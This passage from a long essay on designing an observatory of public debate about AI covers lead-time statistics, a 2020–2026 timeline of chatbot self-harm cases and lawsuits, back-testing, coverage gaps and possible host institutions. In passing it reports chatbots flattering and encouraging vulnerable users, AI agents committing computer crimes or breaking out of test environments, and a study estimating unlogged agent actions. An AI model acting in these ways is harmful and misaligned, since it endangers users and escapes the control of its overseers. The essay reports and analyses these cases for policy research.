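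Averaging lead times is usually a mistake because the average leaves out concerns that nobody has acted on. Suppose an observatory follows ten concerns. Four led to decisions after 12, 18, 24 and 30 months. The other six are still open, and the observatory has followed them for 6, 20, 36, 48, 48 and 60 months. The average lead time of the four is 21 months, which would suggest that governments respond within two years.

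Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each patient for as long as the study followed them. Here, nine concerns were open and under observation just before month 12, and eight of them stayed open. The same calculation at each later decision gives

share still open after 30 months = 8/9 × 7/8 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 52%

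More than half of the concerns would have no decision after 30 months, so the median lead time would be longer than that by an unknown amount. The method assumes that recent concerns will fare much like older ones. That may be false for AI if legislatures are speeding up, so an observatory should also compare concerns by the year they first appeared.

### Chatbots and self-harm, 2020 to 2026

Existing trackers caught most steps in the debate about chatbots and self-harm, but no single one caught them all.

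| Date | Step | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Nabla's test of GPT-3 | AI Incident Database, now as an "issue" |
| March 2023 | Belgian death; Michel's response | AI Incident Database and OECD, both with dates in the same week |
| November 2023 | A 13-year-old American who had confided in a Character.AI chatbot dies by suicide | The press, when her family sued later |
| February 2024 | Setzer's death | Both databases, after the October lawsuit |
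| December 2024 | A Texas mother sues Character.AI over her son's self-harm | AI Incident Database |
| 2025 | The APA's warning to regulators | AI Incident Database, as an incident |
| April to October 2025 | Surveys on emotional support from AI | Pollsters, two years after the Belgian case |
| August 2025 | Parents of a 16-year-old sue OpenAI | Both databases |
| November 2025 | New York's law on companion chatbots takes effect | Lists of state laws |
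| January 2026 | Google and Character.AI agree to settle several families' lawsuits | AI Incident Database, as an update on Setzer's case |
| 2026 | Nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states | Future of Privacy Forum |
| June to October 2026 | Florida, British Columbia and eight more US states sue OpenAI | The press and legal analysts |

The entry for November 2023 comes from *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which collected real cases from news reports. The entry shows that a death can come many months before the public debate about it.

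Over the six years, a complaint about what a chatbot told a suicidal person became one part of a much wider case. Nabla's objection was that the model lacked medical expertise. The Belgian reports were about a chatbot that encouraged a vulnerable adult, and Setzer's mother complained of missing guardrails and her son's romantic dependence on a chatbot. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also argue that ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion work to build dependence, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent. Their complaints extend to AI agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of such agents. Some of the states want to restrict the development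 of self-improving AI unless developers can demonstrate its alignment with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

Different parties raised the concern at each stage: a health company, a widow, a bereaved mother, psychologists and then state officials. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general had joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so an observatory should record them as one argument with eight official supporters. Otherwise it would greatly overstate how much new reasoning appeared that day. Sources also differ on the number of private suits. Bernard and Hendrix attribute four that week to the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026)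 and its co-counsel, while the group's press release announces three.

Companies and courts answered parts of the argument. According to Wikipedia, Chai's founder acknowledged the Belgian case and said the company was working on the model's safety. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports that in May 2025 a judge in a case against Character.AI declined to rule that a chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. After the 16-year-old's death, OpenAI promised easier access to emergency services and stronger protections for teenagers. In November 2025 it blamed his suicide on "misuse" of its technology, according to a Guardian headline cited in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026). An observatory would record that reply as a reasoned refusal, even if its staff found the reason unconvincing.

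Surveys came late to this debate. Mengesha and colleagues cite a spring 2025 survey in which 12% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions for emotional support, and an October 2025 survey in which 35% of adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least weekly. In CIP's 2025 Global Dialogues, 87.4% of participants feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 73.1% supported actively discouraging attachment. Among parents, 54.5% used AI companions themselves, compared with 42.2% of other participants. These figures start in 2025, so they can't show whether the Belgian case or Setzer's changed opinion or behaviour.

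By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the laws in New York, California and Hawaii as already in force and the other nine as starting in 2027. Many require crisis protocols and bar chatbots from misrepresenting themselves as licensed professionals. This ban closely matches the APA's warning, but a matching subject is the weakest grade of link. A hearing transcript or a sponsor's statement would be needed to show that the warning influenced the laws.

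Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have each passed a chatbot law and sued OpenAI. All eight states are suing under consumer protection statutes, which are general laws that AI policy trackers tend to leave out. Someone relying on a tracker would therefore see the new chatbot laws but miss the older ones that officials are using in court.

The new laws also only partly address the concern. *Evaluating safeguarding* notes that California's and New York's rules respond to expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm but miss distress that builds gradually and indirectly. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. An observatory that recorded only that a law had passed would treat the concern as resolved too early.

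New York's law took effect 61 months after Nabla's test, 32 months after the Belgian reports and 13 months after the lawsuit over Setzer's death. Each figure is a defensible lead time, depending on when the concern began, so an observatory should publish the starting point with the number. All three would be shorter if counted to the day the legislature adopted the law, which better marks when the decision was made.

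### Testing the archive on the past

A back-test could show whether the archive would have helped anyone at the time, which a detailed history of one debate does not. Analysts restore the archive to its state on a past date, such as the end of 2022, leaving out even records of earlier events that were added later. They apply a fixed rule, such as raising an alarm for any concern that has reached three kinds of forum and is still growing, and compare the alarms with what followed. They have to define an important concern beforehand, for example as one that later involved documented harm to many people. If "important" only means that a legislature acted, the test measures how well the archive predicts politics.

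Suppose the frozen archive contains 200 concerns, of which 10 later proved important, and the rule raises 40 alarms.

| | Proved important | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 8 | 32 |
| **No alarm** | 2 | 158 |

Recall, the share of important concerns that the rule caught, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision, the share of alarms that were right, is 8 out of 40, or 20%. Forty concerns picked at random would include two important ones on average, so the rule caught four times as many as chance would. With only ten important concerns, though, the true recall could plausibly be from 49% to 94%. Chance is also a weak baseline. If picking the 40 concerns with the most newspaper coverage caught seven, the observatory would have added very little for its cost.

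The self-harm debate would probably have failed this test at the end of 2022, when the record consisted of one company's experiment. By spring 2023 it had added only one death and a minister's remark. By the end of 2024 newspapers had covered the concern and a second American family had sued. An alarm then would have come almost a year before New York's law took effect, but after Setzer's death.

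Forecasts are easier to score than concerns because they have a number and a date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions about AI, including his own. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd joined the LEAP forecasting panel in August 2025 and estimated that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September 2026. For three of his five formal forecasts, the result fell within the range he gave, and the other two forecasts were much too slow.

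Todd's informal statements are harder to score than his LEAP forecasts. Reviewing an article he published in March 2025, he judges "about three" of its expectations on track and "three or four" too slow. He interpreted and scored his own statements, and the scores are approximate because the statements were. The archived copy he links to dates from February 2026, so it wouldn't show any edits made in the first eleven months. Most public argument about AI is more like Todd's article than his LEAP forecasts, so an observatory would have to turn vague worries into claims that someone could later check.

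The most serious objection to the back-test is that hindsight shapes which concerns analysts match. Nabla's test looks like the first warning only because we know what came later. The AI Incident Database's description of the test mentions medical documentation, diagnosis and treatment, but not suicide. The exchange with the mock patient appears only in the report attached to the entry, beside complaints about the model's advice on relaxation. Researchers look for earlier versions of concerns that became famous, but rarely do so for concerns that faded. Important concerns will therefore seem to have started earlier and spread more steadily than they did, and any alarm rule will look better than it is.

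An observatory can reduce this bias by freezing the matches along with the documents, so that an archive frozen at 2022 excludes any link that coders made in 2026. When no matches exist from the time, coders who don't know which concerns are under test can search equally hard for the origins of each concern in a random set, including forgotten ones. Neither precaution works fully, because coders in 2026 still know about the lawsuits. A language model trained on recent text has also learned the outcome, so any model used for matching needs a training cut-off before the freeze date.

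The stronger reply is to test alarms against future events instead of past ones. An observatory could publish its alarms every year, with the rule that produced them and a date by which each should be judged, and leave the scoring to people who had no part in raising them. Any later change to the matches would then be detectable. But if lead times resemble those in the self-harm debate, it would take between one and five years before the first alarms could be judged.

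## Measuring what the record leaves out

A test of an observatory's alarms covers only the concerns in its archive. If nobody collects the complaints of Kenyan care workers, no alarm about them will go off, and nobody will count that as a miss. This problem can get worse as the archive grows, because people tend to assume a large record is complete.

Suppose 30% of the people who argue about AI worry mainly about jobs, but only 15% of those quoted in newspapers do. An archive of 400 newspaper statements would give an estimate of about 15%, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. An archive of 40,000 would give about the same estimate, with a margin of 0.35 points. Both estimates are about 15 points too low, but the second looks ten times as precise. Incident trackers can mislead readers in the same way. For example, the 9,705 entries behind *When AI Fails, What's Next?* all come from the news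 media.

Early choices of source also tend to persist. Staff at a new observatory would probably start with English-language newspapers and a few parliaments, then find more sources by following the references in those. Overton, an index of policy documents, has a similar problem. Its software detects references between policy documents by comparing them with documents already in the index, so it misses citations to a ministry's reports if Overton never collected them. Murat and colleagues found more of these references in recent documents and suggest that the index's growth may be a reason. An increase in references over time might therefore look like governments learning more from one another when part of it comes from Overton's expansion.

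### Three kinds of silence

Suppose the archive has nothing from Bolivian farmers about software that sets crop insurance payments. There are three possible explanations:

- **No debate took place.** The farmers don't use such software, or don't mind it.
- **Debate took place, but the observatory did not capture it.** The farmers argued at co-operative meetings or on local radio, and the searches missed them.
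- **Nobody looked.** The staff never searched for anything from Bolivia.

All three leave no record in the archive, but an official who takes this to mean "no objections" is right only in the first case.

Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, draw a similar distinction for lists of the AI systems that governments use. They compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. They call it a "structural omission" when a register has no field for a piece of information, and a "reporting omission" when officials leave the field blank. Registers rarely had fields for appeals, risks, legal bases or outside evaluation, so a count of systems with an appeals procedure would mostly measure how the forms were designed. Adding fields did not solve the problem, because registers with many fields often had many blanks. A blank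 appeals field could mean that the agency has no appeals procedure or that an official skipped the question.

### A coverage grid

An observatory can keep the three kinds of silence apart with a coverage grid. The rows combine a region, a language and a social group, and the columns are forums. Each cell is either searched, with the number of statements found, or searched and empty, or not searched. Here is an invented example for one concern, automated decisions about welfare benefits, in one year:

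| Whose statements | Newspapers | Parliament | Consultations | Local meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claimants in Britain (English)** | 140 | 22 | 9 | not searched |
| **Claimants in Brazil (Portuguese)** | 12 | 3 | searched, empty | not searched |
| **Migrant claimants in Germany (Arabic)** | not searched | searched, empty | searched, empty | not searched |

The last column is the most useful, because claimants probably do much of their arguing at local meetings, where nobody has looked. A chart of the 186 statements in the archive would not show this.

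The label "searched, empty" is informative only if the search was likely to find statements that exist. If a cell really contains five statements and the search has a 70% chance of finding each one independently, the chance that it misses all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. If it has only a 20% chance of finding each one, that rises to 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the empty result means very little. Staff can estimate the search's success rate by asking local speakers to collect some relevant statements beforehand and then checking how many of them the search returns. Until then, "not searched" is the less misleading label. Each cell also needs the date of its last search, since a forum that was empty in 2024 may have many posts by 2026.

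A complete grid of ten regions, 15 languages, ten social groups and eight forums would have 12,000 cells. Many of these combinations barely exist, and the staff could search perhaps a few hundred a year. They would pick the cells where they expect to find something, which repeats the original bias. Choosing some cells at random each year would limit this with little extra work.

### Turning counts into shares

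The counts in the grid are hard to compare without knowing how much material the staff searched for each country. Britain has 140 newspaper statements and Brazil has 12, almost a twelvefold difference. But if the staff searched 100,000 British articles and 20,000 Brazilian ones, the rates are 140 and 60 per 100,000, a little over a twofold difference. With only 12 statements, the Brazilian rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 105.

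The choice of denominator can reverse the order of the two countries. If 7,000 of the British articles and 400 of the Brazilian ones were about benefits, the concern appeared in 2% of the British coverage of benefits and 3% of the Brazilian coverage. An observatory should choose more than one such rate before seeing the results and publish them all.

Aviation researchers have better denominators than researchers in most fields. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites work by Barnett that combined records of fatal events with traffic figures to calculate the risk of death per boarding in each decade. But what each accident database covers depends on its jurisdiction, reporting mandate and threshold for inclusion. One large archive, for example, leaves out aircraft with fewer than six seats, so anyone using it would have to remove flights on those aircraft from the traffic figures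 too.

Apart from the miles driven by self-driving cars, AI has few comparable denominators. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* reports that no major regulator has a method for converting counts of adverse events in AI-assisted healthcare into rates. Dividing by every output a model produces, including those no clinician sees, would make the rate look much lower than dividing by the number of patients whose treatment the model affected.

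### Estimating the missing records from two lists

The grid shows where staff have not searched but not how much they missed where they did. Ecologists faced the same problem in counting animals. They catch some, mark and release them, catch a second batch, and see how many of the second batch have marks. This is called capture-recapture, and it also works with two lists of records. The simplest version is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

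*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of records on the two lists, *m* is the number on both, and *N* is the estimated total, including records on neither list. Suppose two trackers hold 300 and 200 concerns, with 60 in common. The second tracker has 60 of the first one's 300, or 20%. If its 200 concerns are also 20% of all the concerns that exist, the total is 1,000. Together the trackers hold 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 concerns, or 44% of that total. Even with 60 matches, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 800 to 1,175, which puts the coverage between 37% and 55%.

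Researchers have used the method for very different purposes. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies an elaborate version to deaths in the Gaza conflict. Software engineers treat the defects each inspector finds as a list and estimate how many defects remain.

Das and Guha's work provides real numbers for AI, though for government systems and not for debate. Two of the lists they compared, one national and one international, had 17 French records in common. These made up 14.2% of one list and 21.3% of the other, so the lists must have held 120 and 80 records. The formula gives a total of about 565. For small numbers, statisticians prefer Chapman's version:

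*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

The estimated total is 544, with a plausible range of about 345 to 743, so the 183 distinct French records would be roughly a third of it. But some lists count systems and others count use cases, so two records that look different may describe the same software.

Missed matches push the estimate up. In the example of the two trackers, if staff recognised only 40 of the 60 matches, the formula would give 1,500 instead of 1,000. Allmendinger and colleagues told the language model that merged their incident records to keep two records apart when unsure, because a missed match leaves a duplicate while a wrong match erases an incident. This rule is sensible for building a list, but it makes capture-recapture estimates too high. False entries also inflate the total. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper about computer-checked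 proofs, calculates the error when one list is complete and correct. If only 80% of the entries on the other list are genuine, the estimate is 1/0.8, or 1.25, times the true total. Machine-made trackers would be especially prone to false entries.

The method also assumes that nothing joins or leaves the total between the two counts. New concerns about AI appear all the time, so both lists should cover the same fixed period.

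### When both lists read the same newspapers

The assumption most likely to fail for AI trackers is that the two lists are independent. Suppose 1,000 concerns exist, newspapers report 400 of them, and two trackers that read only newspapers list 300 and 200 of those 400. If each tracker's staff choose independently among the newspaper stories, the lists will have about 150 concerns in common, and the formula gives 300 × 200 / 150 = 400. The trackers together list 350 concerns, so their coverage appears to be 88%, but it is actually 35%. The formula has correctly estimated the number of concerns in newspapers, but the 600 that newspapers don't report have no effect on it.

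The estimated total can also be too high if the editors of one tracker deliberately look for stories that the other has missed, because this shrinks the overlap.

Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor "likely draw on substantially overlapping" sources. They cite a 1993 paper on capture-recapture in epidemiology but estimate harm in other ways. Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incident trackers. Allmendinger and colleagues have released their merged data, so someone could attempt one, but the result would mostly show how many newsworthy incidents the trackers had missed.

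The nearest published use is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), which estimates how many actions by AI agents are missing from every log. In the main experiment, Theodoro simultaneously shut down the software that carried each of two kinds of log from the agents to storage, so the logs lost records together. A third, separate record was the state of the system at the end of the run. With all three records, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of the 277 runs that Theodoro analysed. Without the end-state record, it did so in only 10.

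In another test, with simulated losses, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end-state record could not show. The interval then contained the true value only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so an analyst would have had no reason to doubt the estimate. Theodoro concludes that people have to check the conditions by examining how the records were produced. An observatory would therefore need to find out where each tracker gets its material before comparing the totals. A list from a union's grievance files or a telephone helpline would be far more useful than a third tracker that relies on the news.

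### Audits, source removal and abstention

People who are missing from the record can supply such a list. Suppose an observatory pays 40 home-care workers to write down every concern about AI that they heard at work in the past year, and where they heard it. If they list 50 distinct concerns and 15 are in the archive, the archive covers about 30% of this group's concerns, with a plausible range of 19% to 44%. The staff could also use the places the workers mention to decide which columns of the grid to search next.

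The workers should also check the matches, because staff might file "the phone decides when I leave a client" under surveillance when the worker was complaining about abandoning someone halfway through a meal. An audit by young people could start to supply the children's own accounts that Jiao and colleagues lack. Auditors will tend to be more confident and better connected than their peers, so an audit probably still overstates coverage.

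A different check is to remove the sources one at a time and recalculate each finding. Suppose an archive of 1,000 statements has 600 from a news service, 250 from parliaments and 150 from consultations:

| | Job loss | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| **All sources** | 21% | 20% |
| **Without the news service** | 7.5% | 20% |
| **Without parliaments** | 25% | 20% |
| **Without consultations** | 24% | 20% |

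Readers should know that job loss ranks as the leading concern only because of one source, the news service. It may in fact be the leading concern, since the news service may include the views of workers who never write to a consultation.

Some existing collections could do poorly on this test. Without the OECD's monitor, only 188 of Jiao and colleagues' 1,331 incidents remain. The largest block of records in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) comes from a single independent research site. The paper warns that its counts "track who publishes", and that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible. As a result, a careless reader could conclude that the most open companies have the most dangerous products.

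Restricting the sources can also change the mix of harms recorded. Malicious use accounts for 43% of Allmendinger and colleagues' 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that they could match to company filings, while AI system failures rise from 13% to 30%. The main reason seems to be that nobody has named a company in many cases of malicious use.

Source removal can miss a bias that all the sources share. If every source in an archive relies on journalists, removing any one source may change nothing, and the findings will look robust despite the shared bias.

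An observatory should publish no figure when the evidence is too thin to support one. Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate in such cases and count the abstention as a finding. If 3 of 20 statements from a group mention surveillance, the estimate is 15%, but the plausible range is 5% to 36%, which is too wide for useful comparisons. Most blanks will be for groups already underrepresented in the record, and busy readers may mistake a blank for a zero, so each blank should come with a reason and an estimate of what filling it would take, such as 200 more statements or one Swahili-speaking researcher.

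### Gaps that no measurement reveals

All of these tools work only if the missing argument left a trace that somebody could find. Capture-recapture can't count anything that had no chance of appearing on either list.

Some of the most informed arguments about AI take place inside companies and governments. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that when developers keep their incident records to themselves, outsiders can't analyse the incidents or hold the developers to account. The founder of the AI Incident Database writes that efforts to share safety data are probably at an impasse, and recommends that companies integrate their legal and engineering departments better. Companies and governments keep their internal arguments private too. An engineer who opposed a product's release may have given better reasons than any newspaper printed, but only meeting minutes would record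 them. Lawsuits and leaks reveal some of this material years later, but mostly from companies where something went wrong, so it would be a mistake to use it to estimate what happens elsewhere.

Countries without free debate are harder still to measure, because the grid can mislead there. State newspapers may publish thousands of statements about AI, so the cell would be marked "searched" and show a large number, even though critics may have said nothing or spoken only to friends. A note on whether people could speak safely would warn readers, but nobody can calculate what people would have said. Exiles can describe some of the arguments, though they differ from the people who stayed. If approaching critics inside the country might endanger them, the staff should leave the cell unsearched and explain why.

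Some people also don't describe their concerns in terms of AI. The OECD's monitor includes only news events that mention AI concepts. A tenant who complains about a steep rent increase won't mention AI if she doesn't know that her landlord's software set the price. Researchers could investigate a random sample of rent complaints to see which involved software, but the landlords would have to co-operate. The reporting funnel misses harms that nobody attributes to AI, and an archive of debate misses the arguments about them.

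Other people know that AI is involved but describe their objection in words an AI researcher would not think to search for. For example, someone may say that a chatbot imitating a dead relative is a failure of duty to the dead. The codebook determines whether the observatory collects and counts that objection.

### Whether a codebook shuts people out

Genome editing, the alteration of DNA, raises a similar problem. In 2015 an international summit concluded that it would be irresponsible to make inheritable changes to human DNA in the clinic without evidence of safety and a "broad societal consensus". In *Building Capacity for a Global Genome Editing Observatory*, Benjamin Hurlbut, Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and colleagues (2018) asked what that consensus would be about. Germany starts from human dignity, which its constitution protects. Canadian law refers to the integrity of the human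 genome. In the United States, the main regulator may consider only safety and efficacy. Hurlbut and colleagues argue that if scientists decide beforehand which issues are worth debating, everyone loses the chance to learn from these traditions.

Saha, Hurlbut and colleagues (2018), in a second article under the same title, describe how this excludes people. Expert forums tend to discuss risks and benefits first, because these seem to have technical answers, and leave dignity and rights for later. Starting there favours people who can talk about error rates. Those who object on other grounds find their concerns left off the agenda, and agreement among the remaining participants looks like a general consensus. For example, if experts treat genome editing as a small extension of ordinary medicine, its eugenic implications will seem too remote to discuss. Saha and colleagues want people to agree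 first on which questions to ask, and in whose terms.

A codebook also fixes the questions early, and some evidence suggests it can exclude people in the same way. When Jiao and colleagues applied categories from general studies of AI harm to incidents involving children, some cases did not fit without losing something important. They added types such as sexualisation, sexual exploitation and compulsive use, and these three alone covered 526 of the 1,331 incidents, or 40%. The older categories would still have included those children, but under headings too general to show what had happened to them.

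Their codebook also has types with no incidents. One is "anxiety / distress", although coders placed 36 incidents under the related type "emotional distress". A reader who relied on the zero count would think that no child had been anxious.

Broad categories can also hide missing disclosures. Using a list of 24 risk types, Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had not disclosed the relevant type in half of incidents. The figure fell to 42% with seven broader domains, and to 26% when any mention of harm from AI counted. For damage to society, such as harm to public information, the three figures were 98%, 58% and 33%. Much of the apparent improvement comes from counting a warning about inaccurate chatbots as a warning about the health of public debate. If an observatory reports at only one level of detail, its choice of level will affect how large the gap appears.

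Still, a codebook is less harmful than a closed agenda in one respect. People in a debate can say whatever they like, and if the observatory keeps the texts, a later team can recode them. A citizen who stayed away from a meeting because her question was not on the agenda leaves nothing to recode. This advantage is lost if staff search only for concerns already in the codebook, because the other texts never enter the archive. The observatory should therefore collect some texts without using the codebook, for example by saving every AI-related letter to the editor from a random set of newspapers.

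The observatory can then test the codebook by comparing how often coders mark different speakers' statements "none of these". Suppose they do so for 5% of 200 statements by officials and 25% of 200 statements by religious groups. The 20-point difference is far larger than the margin of error of about 7 points, so the codebook fits officials much better than religious groups. Adding one code for "religious objections" would be a poor fix, because it would group statements by who made them and lose what the speakers argued.

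It might be better to use two codebooks. A ministry and a coalition of churches, or a company and a union, could each write one, and coders would apply both to the same texts. With a language model, the second round of coding takes little extra work, though each codebook would need its own hand-coded sample.

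## Who would run an observatory and who would use it

An observatory that lets a company and a union write rival codebooks still needs someone to pay the coders, maintain the archive and decide who may search it. Its host will influence all of this. Academics and governments have tried several kinds of host, some for other technologies, and a few detailed proposals exist for AI.

### Ten years of watching nanotechnology

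In 2002 David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz, two American scholars of science policy, proposed what they called real-time technology assessment. They wanted social scientists to work beside the laboratories and report back while researchers could still change course. Their plan combined four activities:

- studying how society had dealt with comparable technologies in the past
- mapping who was doing which research and who was paying for it
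- following media coverage and the opinions of the public and scientists, as an early warning of conflict
- discussing possible futures with citizens and scientists, and checking whether any of this changed the research.

Starting in 2005, the US National Science Foundation funded a large trial by giving the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University two successive five-year grants of just over $6 million each. Colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison did much of the work on media and opinion. In 2008 the center held a national forum in which groups of citizens in six places discussed using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities.

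One of its early surveys found that leading nanotechnology researchers worried more than the public did about pollution and health effects. In Pew's survey about AI, experts were more hopeful than the public on every subject. An observatory therefore can't assume that experts will always be less worried than the public.

The center shows that one network of researchers can poll people, read the press and convene citizens for a decade. It is weaker evidence that early warning works, because nanotechnology never caused the kind of public fight that the center could have warned about. Its funding ended because the foundation supported such centers for at most ten years, whatever the quality of their work. That limit suits a research programme better than an archive, which becomes more useful with age. If a similar center for AI had opened in 2015, its funding would have ended in 2025, before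 AI agents began breaking out of their test environments.

### The genome editing observatory

In *A global observatory for gene editing* (2018), Jasanoff and Hurlbut proposed a standing body for that technology, and later that year they worked out its design with Krishanu Saha and others. The observatory would collect ethical and policy responses to genome editing from around the world, analyse where they agreed and conflicted, and hold regular discussions on neglected questions. Saha and colleagues complained that existing public dialogues were often "one-shot affairs".

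Eight months after the first article appeared, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls. The observatory did not start work until 2020. Founders need time to find money and staff, so when people propose an observatory because a technology is moving fast, the event that confirms their concern will probably happen before the observatory opens.

Saha and colleagues promised that the observatory would not "prescribe particular courses of action", unlike the many expert bodies that gave advice on behalf of all humanity. That promise conflicts with the observatory's call for a charter on human dignity in 2025, the year it held an international summit.

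This is hard to reconcile with the promise, because a charter sets out what governments should protect. Dignity is also one of the disputed terms, as the founders' own comparison of German and American law had shown. A scientist who thinks mostly about safety could fairly ask whether the observatory's staff will record her arguments as carefully as those of people who use the same terms as the staff's employer.

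A charter could reasonably be defended as a way to bring dignity and rights back into the debate, which the founders wanted to do from the start. They had also never claimed to be neutral about speed. Saha and colleagues rejected the idea that a competitive race leaves no time to deliberate, and wrote that consensus might mean a temporary agreement to slow or stop some research.

If the director of an AI observatory signed a letter asking companies to pause development, every later chart that showed rising support for a pause would look like campaigning, even if the coding was flawless. The risk comes mainly from convening discussions, since people who bring others together usually hope that something will come of it. It would be safer for the staff who keep the archive to make no recommendations and to let anyone else, including the conveners, use the archive to support theirs.

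### Observatories with an end date

Several AI observatories opened in Europe around 2019 and 2020. The Observatory on Society and Artificial Intelligence was part of AI4EU, a research project that the EU funded for three years from 2019. Germany set up an observatory in its labour ministry, and the European Commission ran AI Watch through its own research service. An observatory inside a research project has to find a new sponsor every few years, while one inside a ministry has steadier funding as long as ministers stay interested.

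The Asia AI4D Observatory opened in February 2026. *LIRNEasia leads new Asia Observatory on Responsible AI Innovations for Development* (Perera, 2026) describes it as a three-year project led by the research organisation LIRNEasia with the East-West Management Institute, JustJobs Network and EngageMedia. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry support it. In the first year the partners are comparing existing AI indices, mapping six "enablers" of AI such as data, computing power and skills, and setting up a network of practitioners. Policy work, training and at least one large meeting will follow in the second and third years.

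The partners will keep the country comparisons up to date for those three years, and Perera does not describe any arrangement after that. Judging by the self-harm debate, three years may be too short to follow a concern until the first law on it passes. The observatory will also collect examples of responsible AI rather than arguments about AI. But it plans to include the priorities of women, disabled people and Indigenous communities across South and Southeast Asia, where most trackers collect little. Its partners could keep a dated record of what those groups say at the planned policy dialogues, which would take little extra work because the partners will already be there.

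Brazil's observatory, OBIA, has a more promising host in NIC.br, the organisation that registers internet addresses ending in .br. NIC.br earns its income from those registrations, so it doesn't depend on grants, and it has years of experience repeating the same survey questions about how Brazilians use the internet. Few other countries could copy the arrangement exactly, but many have a body with reliable funding, such as a national statistics office with a guaranteed budget or a regulator that charges fees.

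### A unit inside the European Parliament

On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution proposing a "European Parliament AI observatory". The vote was 405 to 133 with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The resolution is an own-initiative report, a non-binding expression of the Parliament's opinion. The observatory will exist only if the Parliament's leadership creates it.

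Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, a Greek member of the centre-right group, drafted the text for the Committee on Constitutional Affairs. In his draft report of March 2026, he asked for a permanent analytical unit within the Parliament's administration that would serve all committees. It would have no power to regulate or enforce rules. It would look for gaps and overlaps among EU laws on AI, help monitor the AI systems that the Parliament itself uses, and support the monitoring of elections. He also wanted the Parliament to build its own institutional memory of the subject, by which he seems to have meant knowledge of how AI affects public institutions. The same unit could also keep a record of the arguments about AI, if someone gave it that task.

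The adopted resolution includes three proposals that were not in the draft. Kefalogiannis had called for systematic assessment of the risks that AI poses to democratic processes, and EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) reports that the resolution calls for assessing opportunities as well. The resolution also calls for new rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as protection of a person's likeness, and would have the observatory evaluate AI laws after they take effect.

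Someone must have argued for each addition to Kefalogiannis's draft. He was due to present it to members of national parliaments on 14 April, according to the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026), and the Greek news site Cretalive (2026) reported on 13 October that the committee had approved it. To explain the additions, an observatory of deliberation would have to compare the committee's amendments, including failed ones, with what members and outsiders said between those dates. The observatory's own founding text would be a good first test of its methods.

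"Budget-neutral" is the most questionable part of the plan. The unit would use existing staff and services. Suppose it coded 200 statements a year in each of the EU's 24 official languages, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points in each language. If two people read each statement and take ten minutes over it, the work comes to

24 × 200 × 2 × 10 minutes = 96,000 minutes = 1,600 hours

or roughly one official's working year. The Parliament could probably absorb this, and it already employs people who read all 24 languages, as almost no university does. But someone would also have to collect the texts, match the concerns, search the empty cells of the coverage grid and pay outside auditors. A unit without its own budget is also easy to dissolve, because its managers can simply move the staff back.

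A parliamentary unit would be fairly independent of companies and of the Commission, whose work it would help to check, but much less independent of the Parliament. If a committee ignored an objection, the unit would have to record that its own client had failed to reply.

Another proposal, made in the *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026) to the leaders who propose the Parliament's committee structure, is a standing committee on AI and robotics. A committee could question commissioners in public and draft amendments, which a unit of analysts cannot do. But it would be poorly suited to keeping the record, because its members are there to win arguments. The two proposals are compatible, and a committee would at least regularly read the analysts' work.

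### A public body for civil society

Rachel Coldicutt's *People Not Code* starts from her view that British governments habitually act on a digital harm only after it has reached a large part of the population. She writes that people in the industry had shared concerns about children's safety online since at least the early 2000s, but Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act until 2023.

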